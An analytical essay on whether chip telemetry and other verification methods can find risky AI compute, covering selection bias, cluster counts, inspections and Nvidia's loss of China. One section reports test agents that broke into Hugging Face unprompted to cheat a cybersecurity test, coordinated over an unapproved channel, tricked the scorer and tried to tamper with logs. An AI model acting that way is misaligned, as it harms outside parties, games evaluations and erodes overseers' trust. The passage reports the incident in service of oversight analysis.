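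The verifier still has to choose a threshold. Laws often use 10²⁶ operations to identify the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and achieves 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 43,000 H100s for three months, or 11,000 for a year. A developer willing to train for a year could therefore stay under a threshold of 40,000 H100e, so the threshold should be well below the number of chips needed to finish in three months.

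In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters, 8 risky clusters were governed and 12 were not. Suppose that 3 of those 20 are frontier clusters that could each do 100 units of harm, and that the other 17 could each do 1. If all 3 frontier clusters are governed, the verifier sees only 8 of the 20 risky clusters but 305 of the 317 units of possible harm, or 96 per cent. Selection among the small clusters therefore matters little as long as the list of frontier clusters is complete. If one frontier cluster is ungoverned and a small one is governed in its place, the verifier sees only 65 per cent of the possible harm.

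### How hard large clusters are to hide

Physical size is the main reason to think a complete list is possible. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and builders need permits and a power supply. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls data centres above 100,000 H100e "hard to hide" and says intelligence services could probably locate those as small as about 10,000.

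A visible building is only a candidate for the list, though, because someone still has to find out what is inside. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, and note that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware rather than AI supercomputers. They add that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, although nobody had yet shown that this was possible for an AI supercomputer.

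Some researchers accept that the largest clusters are visible but don't think watching them is enough. The draft treaty would require clusters above only 16 H100e to be monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for data centres, because a developer might link several sites of about 5,000 chips each. It cites an estimate that around 500 data centres have more than 10 megawatts, and many of these could host such a site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, agrees that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, but argues that a developer could spread a large training run over many small sites. The dispute is therefore mostly about what smaller clusters can do.

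### Owners and users

Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, or companies with very large data-centre fleets, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A regulator could learn where most of the world's capacity is by asking these companies, which are all subject to American law.

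But the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge fleets but use many of their chips for other work, such as recommending videos. Google also rents many out. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives newer estimates for each developer.

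| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
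| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31 per cent of the 20 million sold, but not all of those chips were running yet. If a chip typically starts work three months after its sale, about 16 million H100e were in operation and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation and the developers used 51 per cent. The developers' share was therefore probably "less than half", but this is not certain.

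Even on the middle estimate, about 10 million H100e were running for users other than the five best-known developers. On paper, that would be enough for 100 clusters of 100,000 H100e. Epoch suggests that these users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and work in biology, robotics and image generation. Most of this computing is presumably harmless, but a list of the five best-known developers clearly doesn't cover all the large clusters.

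All five are also American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese developers, though some are competitive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of ownership at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. That share is about a million H100e, much of it from Huawei, whose chips an American vendor can't monitor.

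A data centre's user can change while its owner stays the same. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. It is also not always clear who counts as the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch thinks that including this work might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

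The case for a short list may get stronger. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's capacity and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that chip production could keep up with that growth for long.

### Serious incidents at the leading developers

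Events in 2026 suggest that a verifier with good access to frontier clusters would find much more than harmless work, which is nearly all the data would show if the selection argument applied fully to these clusters.

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's finding that the agents did this without instruction, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the summary of their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate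 test environments, communicated through an unapproved channel. They spent days working out how to trick the program that scored the test, and tried to tamper with logs.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

These incidents deserve more weight than their number alone would justify, because the selection argument depends on what the user intends. A smuggler avoids governed chips because he knows what he plans to do. OpenAI had no such reason to move its test elsewhere, since it did not plan for its agents to attack another company. Unintended harm will occur wherever the developer runs its models, and the most capable models mostly run in frontier clusters.

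The incidents do not show that serious harm is rarer elsewhere, because METR studies the major AI companies and those companies have published some of their own failures. A smaller developer with the same problem might not notice it, and would have less reason to tell anyone. The evidence is good enough to conclude that not all work on frontier clusters is harmless, but a verifier can't use it to determine what share of the world's risky compute those clusters contain.

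### What power readings would have missed

Power and utilisation data would not by themselves have marked the July test as dangerous. Ansari notes that steady high power can reveal a large training run, but the agents were using models in a test. A monitor that looked for training would have had no reason to pick this test out, and one that correctly recognised it as ordinary model use would still have missed the danger.

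The test may also have used only a small part of OpenAI's computing. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that one running copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. If each of the 1,200 agents had its own copy on 30 chips, they would have occupied 36,000 chips, about 2 per cent of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The real share was probably much smaller, because one copy can serve many agents at once. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed among OpenAI's other work.

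More detailed readings from the chips would not solve this. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip receives only a long sequence of simple instructions. Multiplying two grids of numbers looks much the same whether it produces a line of a poem or of an attack program. To recognise the July incident, someone had to look at what the agents wrote and did.

Telemetry has the same weakness with training. Epoch notes that a developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A verifier might know that such a cluster is training models, and even roughly how many operations it performs, without knowing whether one of those models is learning to design pathogens. This fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter, in which an inspector can use a record of computing to decide where to look but then has to examine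 the model.

### Whether the largest clusters are governed

This argument assumes that the largest clusters report. As of early December 2026, most of them do not seem to report through any publicly known governed-chip system.

Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Most of the companies in the last column of the table are hyperscalers. CoreWeave is an American neocloud, and SpaceXAI runs its own data centres in Memphis. Some may have enrolled by choice, and some may rent extra capacity from foreign neoclouds that will have to enrol. But the requirement doesn't cover the main clusters of any of the five developers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) adds that it is still unclear which chip generations the requirement covers.

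Many frontier clusters don't use Nvidia chips. Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and Epoch estimates that they provide almost 4 million of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owns. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, as well as about 500,000 H100e of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs, at one Amazon site in Indiana. A rule about Nvidia's software could not govern any of these chips.

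Nvidia's own figure of over 100,000 GPUs leads to the same conclusion. Even if all 100,000 were B200s and the five developers used them all, these GPUs would provide less than 4 per cent of the capacity the developers used at the end of 2025. The real share is probably lower, since the developers have added a lot of capacity since then and many of the enrolled GPUs must belong to other companies.

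Governed capacity is therefore a third share, separate from what companies own and what they use. The hyperscalers own 71 per cent, the five developers use perhaps 38 per cent, and the governed share of the developers' chips appears to be tiny. Google and Amazon can monitor their own machines and probably know a good deal about what runs on them, but those chips count as governed here only if the monitoring also serves an outside body.

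The United States came close to requiring regular reports on all its large clusters. In 2024, BIS proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on linked clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). Roughly 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak would reach the second threshold. BIS would then have sent each company questions about its plans, safety tests and security, with 30 days to answer. The proposal was meant to carry out a presidential order on AI that ceased to have effect in January 2025.

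### What developers disclose without telemetry

Other laws still require the largest developers to disclose information that a chip could not report. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information and report incidents, and forbids them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

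These thresholds may not capture the same models. Rahman uses an Epoch estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its leading model of August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, although a single model above the Californian threshold brings its developer under that law. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is little deterrent to OpenAI, whose president says it will spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

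Hardware reporting is also becoming more common outside the United States. The remote-access rule of November 2026 lets American companies receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These duties would help complete a list of large clusters abroad, but they would not cover the United States, where several of the largest are.

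Outside evaluators see much more of what the models do. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results could be misleading. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the opening of their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, so OpenAI had some control over what they could publish.

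Nearly all this information comes from the developer or depends on its cooperation. An evaluator can test a model only if the developer provides it, and a company that wants to keep a training run secret can leave it out of its reports. Telemetry would help even though it can't show whether a model is dangerous. If a cluster performed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year and its users declared only 10²⁶, an inspector would know to ask what the rest of the computing was for.

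## The case that the gap can be measured and corrected

An inspector could ask that question because the figures from the chips disagreed with the figures from their users. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements apply the same idea to chips that send no data. They treat telemetry as one source among several and use the others to find out what it misses. Someone who holds this view can accept the whole selection argument and agree that a verifier should not use governed chips to prove that no other chips matter.

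### Three tasks for a verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides verification into three separate tasks: checking that declared workloads are accurate and follow the rules, ruling out undeclared workloads on clusters the verifier knows about, and ruling out undeclared clusters.

Chips could do a lot to help verify the workloads their owners declare. In the most ambitious design, each chip signs a certificate that records which code and data produced a model, and the verifier compares the certificate with the owner's declaration. Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide such certificates, because it reports utilisation and temperature rather than code. Without certificates, a verifier could repeat randomly chosen segments of a declared training run on chips it trusts and check whether the results match.

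Ruling out undeclared workloads on a known cluster is mostly a matter of accounting for its chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the chips were busy throughout and the declared jobs should have needed only 6 million, the owner has 1.2 million chip-hours to explain, enough to run the whole cluster for five days. Telemetry like Nvidia's could support this calculation if the owner could not falsify the data. But inefficient code might explain part of the difference, and an owner could hide a small job within the margin of error.

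Chip data is much less useful for ruling out undeclared clusters, because the verifier receives no certificates from them. An undeclared cluster could even be in another room of a data centre whose declared chips all report. The main exception would be chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence, because a hidden cluster of them would soon be useless. Engineers have not yet shown that they can make such a lock secure against a determined owner, and older chips would keep working without one.

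A violator will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. If the verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 95 per cent of undeclared workloads on known clusters, but only 20 per cent of undeclared clusters, a well-informed violator will build an undeclared cluster. The verifier's chance of catching a violation is then about 20 per cent, and better chip data would not raise it.

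Existing proposals for international AI agreements seem to focus more on monitored facilities and new chips than on detecting hidden capacity, meaning chips whose existence or location the verifier does not know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight such proposals by purpose. It lists 15 kinds of policy for keeping monitored facilities within the rules, 11 for making sure that new chips enter such facilities, and 8 for detecting hidden capacity. Two of the eight proposals contain no policies for detecting hidden capacity.

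Counting kinds of policy is a crude measure of attention, and one good method could be more useful than ten poor ones. Four of the eight are also studies of verification methods rather than complete agreements. But the imbalance is worrying because a regime that cannot find hidden facilities "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show", as Koopmanschap and Barten put it. They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, since progress there may be harder.

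### Evidence from outside the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. They are security features on the chip, taps on the data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three don't rely on data from chips, so they can cover ungoverned clusters.

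The chances of a leak depend on how many people know about a project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A violator would use a smaller, more carefully vetted team, and may need fewer engineers as AI takes over engineering work, but would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

Evading one layer of detection can expose a violator to another. For example, a developer who builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre before, and that company's employees might reveal the project.

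Combining several detection methods helps less if they miss the same clusters. Three methods that each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster have a combined chance of 78 per cent if their results are independent. If all three find only the same clusters, those with large cooling plants and many staff, the combined chance is still 40 per cent.

The six layers are also far from ready. According to the working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, violators could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. In its assessment, the methods that rely on people are the quickest to set up, but it is unclear how effective they are.

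### Random inspection

A random sample can correct for selection if the verifier draws it from a list that does not depend on enrolment. A verifier who sampled from Nvidia's list of enrolled GPUs would learn more only about enrolled GPUs. A manufacturer's production records are much better, because the manufacturer records each chip before anyone decides what to do with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few.

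A fairly small sample can expose a large diversion. Suppose an owner bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's records and asks to see those chips. The chance that the owner still has all 30 is only about 4 per cent. If the owner had sold only 100 chips, the chance would be about 74 per cent, and the inspector would have to ask for about 300 chips to reduce it to 5 per cent.

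The inspector must also check that the chips are genuine. Dummy shells like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme could fool an inspector who only counts boxes, but a Blackwell chip can prove its identity by signing a message. Governed chips therefore make inspections more reliable, but they can't replace inspections.

Inspection can also help estimate how many ungoverned clusters are risky. In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters, an inspector who visited 20 randomly chosen clusters out of the 61 ungoverned ones would find between 2 and 6 risky ones more than nine times out of ten. Scaling up those findings and adding the 8 governed risky clusters gives an estimated total between 14 and 26. This range is much narrower than Manski's bounds of 8 to 69 and includes the true figure of 20.

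All this assumes that inspectors can recognise a risky cluster and that owners have to let them in. If owners can refuse, those with something to hide will refuse more often, and the original selection problem will return on a smaller scale.

### Reweighting and Heckman's model

Where inspections are impossible, an analyst might try to correct the governed-chip data by reweighting it, giving more weight to the kinds of cluster that enrol less often. If half of European clusters and 90% of Asian clusters enrol, each enrolled European cluster counts as 2 and each enrolled Asian cluster as about 1.1. The corrected total is right on average if the workloads are missing at random, meaning that among clusters of the same kind, enrolment doesn't depend on workload.

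That condition fails when risky users avoid governed chips. In the 1,000-cluster example, only 40 per cent of risky clusters are governed, so each governed one should count as 2.5. An analyst who used that weight would correctly estimate 20 risky clusters (8 × 2.5). But to choose that weight, the analyst would already need to know how strongly risky users avoid governed chips. Reweighting also can't represent clusters that have no chance of enrolling. For example, data from Nvidia chips can't show how people use Huawei chips, however the data are weighted.

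Economists have a more ambitious method for cases where selection depends on something they cannot observe. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) describes a simple way to correct for selection and applies it to women's labour supply. In such studies, researchers typically see wages only for people who have jobs, and those people may differ from everyone else in what they could earn. Heckman's model uses one equation to estimate the chance that a person is in the data, then adds a correction term calculated from it to a second equation for the outcome.

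The correction works best when some outside factor changes who gets into the data without changing the outcome. Suppose two regions each have 100 clusters and the same amount of risky compute. In the first, enrolment is voluntary, and 50 clusters enrol, of which 1 is risky. In the second, a new rule raises enrolment to 90 clusters, of which 6 are risky. The rule has brought in 40 reluctant clusters, of which 5 are risky. That is one in eight, compared with one in 50 of the volunteers, which gives the verifier good evidence that reluctant clusters are more likely to be risky.

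If the 10 clusters that still have not enrolled resemble the 40 that the rule brought in, about 1 of them is risky, but all 10 could be. Heckman's model addresses this uncertainty by assuming that the hidden influences on enrolment and on the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but there is no particular reason to expect this for smugglers or secret training runs.

A suitable outside factor is also hard to find. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States changes who enrols, but Nvidia introduced it partly because of concern about diversion, so it probably applies in riskier places. It may also drive some risky users away. A lottery would be better because its result would be unrelated to customers' plans. For example, Nvidia could offer a random half of its customers a discount for enrolling. Without such a factor, the correction relies entirely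 on the assumption of normality, according to MethodAtlas' *Heckman Selection Model*.

### Estimating how many facilities are on no list

Capture-recapture estimates how many members of a group have not been found. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose that one team finds 60 AI facilities from satellite images, and another team, working separately, finds 50 from shipping records. Fifteen facilities appear on both lists. The second team has found 15 of the first team's 60, or a quarter of them. If it has also found a quarter of all facilities, its 50 imply a total of 200:

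total = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different facilities, so about 105 are on neither. Chance could easily move the estimated total by 40 in either direction, but even a rough total would help a verifier who would otherwise not know how many facilities to include when calculating Manski's bounds.

The formula assumes that a facility on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is doubtful for AI facilities because large ones have more staff, deliveries and cooling equipment, which makes them more likely to appear on both lists. The next table supposes that the true number of facilities is 200 and that the two lists are independent within each size category.

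| | True number | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large facilities | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Small facilities | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All facilities | 200 | 60 | 50 | 21 |

Using the bottom row, the verifier gets 60 × 50 ÷ 21, or about 143 facilities. The estimate is 57 too low because both lists tend to include the same large facilities. Calculating each size separately gives the right answer, 100 large and 100 small. But the estimate for small facilities depends on a single match. With two matches it would have been 50, and with none the formula would give no answer.

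Lists that tend to include different facilities produce the opposite error, an overestimate. If a verifier compared Nvidia's enrolment records with a list from smuggling investigators, the two might share very few names, because smugglers seldom enrol. With 5 matches instead of 15, the formula would give 600. Clerical mistakes also raise the estimate if a match is missed because one list records a facility under its owner's name and the other under its tenant's.

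Capture-recapture also leaves out any facility that neither method could have found. If there were another 40 facilities inside military bases, where neither team could find them, the teams would still find the same 95 and calculate the same total of 200, with no sign in their results that the true number was 240. Even a correct total would not tell inspectors where the undiscovered facilities are.

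### What silence can prove

A verifier might learn more from an owner's decision not to report. The theory behind the "full disclosure principle" in Autor's notes comes largely from two papers of 1981. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes could each hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to disclose the exact number.

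Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar conclusion about salesmen and regulated firms that choose which facts to reveal. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell when a firm is withholding something, the regulator should assume the firm has very bad news.

But chip owners often have good reasons to stay silent. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* explains why managers disclose selectively when releasing some of their information would reduce the firm's future income. For example, a neocloud with half its chips idle may not want Nvidia to know this just before they negotiate the price of its next order. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, summarises a model that works like Autor's costly appraisal, in which managers also disclose worse news as the cost of disclosure falls.

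This gives verifiers a practical reason to protect owners' privacy. If a secure system sent the verifier only a pass or a fail, harmless owners would give up less privacy by enrolling, and more of them would probably do so. Not enrolling would then be better evidence that an owner had something to hide.

Owners who cannot report also weaken the signal. *Certification Design with Common Values* notes that when some sellers do not know the quality of their own goods, sellers of bad goods can hide among them. Similarly, owners of old A100s have no way to enrol, so someone with something to hide can pretend to be one of them.

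Milgrom's other condition, that the regulator can detect withholding, is an even bigger problem. A regulator can notice that a company has bought 10,000 Blackwell chips and not enrolled them, but it can't notice that data is missing from a cluster it doesn't know exists. The signal is therefore most informative about owners the regulator already knows about.

If those owners report no data, that is a good reason to inspect them. About one in five ungoverned clusters in the 1,000-cluster example is risky, compared with one in 50 overall, so an inspector who visits ungoverned clusters will find violations about ten times as often as one who picks at random from the whole list. Inspectors should still visit some enrolled firms, because otherwise a firm could enrol its new chips to avoid attention and do undeclared training on its old ones.

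Refusing an inspection that the owner has agreed to is more serious than declining to enrol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that verifiers could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. But a refusal doesn't prove that the owner carried out a secret training run, because a bank might turn inspectors away to protect its customers' data. When evidence is ambiguous, the working paper suggests first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation or more intrusive checks, and using temporary pauses or partial penalties only if doubts remain.

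### Monitoring as a condition of supply

If some owners won't report voluntarily, a government or chip vendor could require them to. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why sellers don't voluntarily disclose everything, and on whether governments should then require disclosure. Nvidia plans to require reporting from neoclouds outside the United States.

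Until now, most customers could buy a chip and decline to enrol it. Under such a requirement, a new buyer who declines has to do without the chip or get one elsewhere. Harmless buyers will mostly enrol, and so will risky ones who have no other source of chips. The governed group should then resemble all new buyers much more closely. Enrolment would no longer be a sign of good conduct, since everyone would have to do it, but a new chip that stopped reporting would be worth investigating.

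The requirement does not cover chips that people already own. If owners hold 10 million H100e that do not report, and vendors then sell 10 million governed H100e a year, coverage will rise from zero to 75 per cent in three years. Any of the original 10 million still in use will not report, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations lasting three months would need less than half a per cent of that 10 million. The requirement also does not cover Huawei's chips, which some buyers may choose for that reason.

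Governments could instead place the duty on whoever holds the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers adding a second processor beside existing chips to report their location, which would need the owner's cooperation or a law. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further by applying its limit of 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) to old and foreign chips as well as new ones. An inspector who found an unmonitored cluster would not have to prove what it had been used for.

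Someone would still have to find the cluster. The draft treaty would use supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and national intelligence to locate existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, governments would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Any chips the search missed would make up a smaller share of the world's capacity each year, although better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

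## Whether risky users actually move to ungoverned chips

Chips that inspectors haven't found matter most if the people using them have something to hide. The worked examples assumed this by putting only 40 per cent of risky clusters on governed chips, compared with 95 per cent of harmless ones, but both figures were invented. The real figures depend on how owners respond when a vendor or government asks them to let their chips report.

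### How a test could work

Fleet Intelligence makes a test possible in principle, because most owners of recent Nvidia data-centre chips have been free to enrol or decline. A researcher could compare those who enrolled with those who declined, leaving out owners of A100s and Huawei chips, who had no choice. The researcher would also need inspections or customer records to learn what the decliners run, because their chips send no data. Without that information, the comparison might show only that large American companies enrol less often than small foreign ones, which is not evidence about risk.

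Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so researchers can also compare how foreign and American purchases change after it starts. The American orders give some idea of how foreign orders would have changed without the requirement. Suppose that the two groups each order 10,000 Nvidia GPUs a month before the requirement, and that a year later American orders have risen to 11,000 while foreign orders have fallen to 9,500. If foreign orders would otherwise have grown as fast as American ones, Nvidia has lost orders for 1,500 GPUs a month because of the requirement. A researcher who looked only at the foreign neoclouds would put the loss at 500.

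The US government announced the remote-access rule only two weeks before Nvidia announced the requirement, and the rule also gives some foreign neoclouds a reason to order less. Some customers may stock up before the requirement begins. Total sales may not change, because Nvidia has more orders than chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected the remote-access rule to have no effect on revenue because of this backlog. If waiting customers buy every chip that a departing customer gives up, the departure will show only in individual companies' orders, which Nvidia keeps private.

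Even a clear fall in orders would not show that the customers who left were risky, since a company might also leave because it dislikes sending telemetry to its supplier. Inspectors would have to compare what the companies that left are running with what the others are running. If they examined 50 companies from each group and found undeclared training at 5 that left and 1 that stayed, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group and the same rates, the counts would be 20 and 4, and chance would be an unlikely explanation, but fewer than 200 companies may have left. Purchase records also would not show whether a company that stays enrolled has moved its sensitive jobs to old A100s.

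Nvidia's requirement still had no announced start date in early December 2026, so nobody can yet have compared purchases before and after it. It is less clear whether anyone has published a comparison of those who enrolled voluntarily and those who declined. Nvidia has the enrolment records but has publicised only a total, with no breakdown by owner or use.

### China's turn away from Nvidia

The closest thing to a test is Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of that market for AI chips before the US export controls of 2022 (Blablová and Rahman, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, 2025). By May 2026, Jensen Huang was putting its share at zero (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Between those dates, American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips and Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about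 it. Tracking may have driven customers away, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The questioning took place in the summer of 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* says that Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia after the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, raised concerns about back doors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US export rules. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in a blog post that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that a secret back door is always a dangerous vulnerability.

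Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the proposed Chip Security Act had added to the regulator's concerns. It also notes that neither the bill nor the ping method requires a back door or a kill switch. But a foreign government may reasonably object to a chip that reports its location to an American company, even if nobody can control the chip remotely.

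According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, officials then issued a directive in August 2025 that forced Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips on security grounds and left about 700,000 H20s without buyers.

Chinese chipmakers gained many of the customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate China's AI server market. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

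Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* reports that sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Over the next three months, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts this at about 2 per cent of the company's total revenue. On 17 November, Kress said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped these shipments.

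The phrase "near zero" also covered only Nvidia's official sales for data centres. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow. The order's combined list price was above $35 billion, which suggests that these companies had not turned against Nvidia.

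### Four explanations

Export bans, industrial policy, fear of foreign control and a wish to hide workloads could each have reduced Nvidia's sales. The order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

| Period | US policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's sales of permitted AI chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bans the H20 | | Stop |
| Summer 2025 | Permits the H20 again | Tells firms not to buy | About $60 million of H20s |
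| January to April 2026 | Licenses the H200 case by case | Withholds approval | No H200 revenue |
| May to July 2026 | Unchanged | Begins to let small numbers in | H200s under 1% of data-centre revenue |
| August to October 2026 | Unchanged | Lets in about 10,000 H200s each for several firms | $2.4 billion of Hopper products |

American bans explain why Nvidia cannot sell China its best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, but not why sales of the H20 and H200 stayed so low after Washington had permitted them. The terms of the H200 licences may be part of the reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists customer screening, independent testing of every chip in the United States, and a limit on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers. But the licences were in place from January to October 2026, and sales rose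 only when Beijing let more chips in. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The bans probably had an indirect effect too, because Washington stopped and restarted China's supply within months, which gave Beijing good reason to want its own chips.

Industrial policy is the explanation that best fits the record. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), Chinese officials considering H200 imports in December 2025 discussed a proposal to bundle every purchase with a set ratio of domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes meetings at which officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for. According to CNA, by July 2026 the officials were reportedly willing to let companies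 buy limited numbers for training but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. A government would do roughly this if it wanted to guarantee sales for its own chipmakers without holding back its best AI developers.

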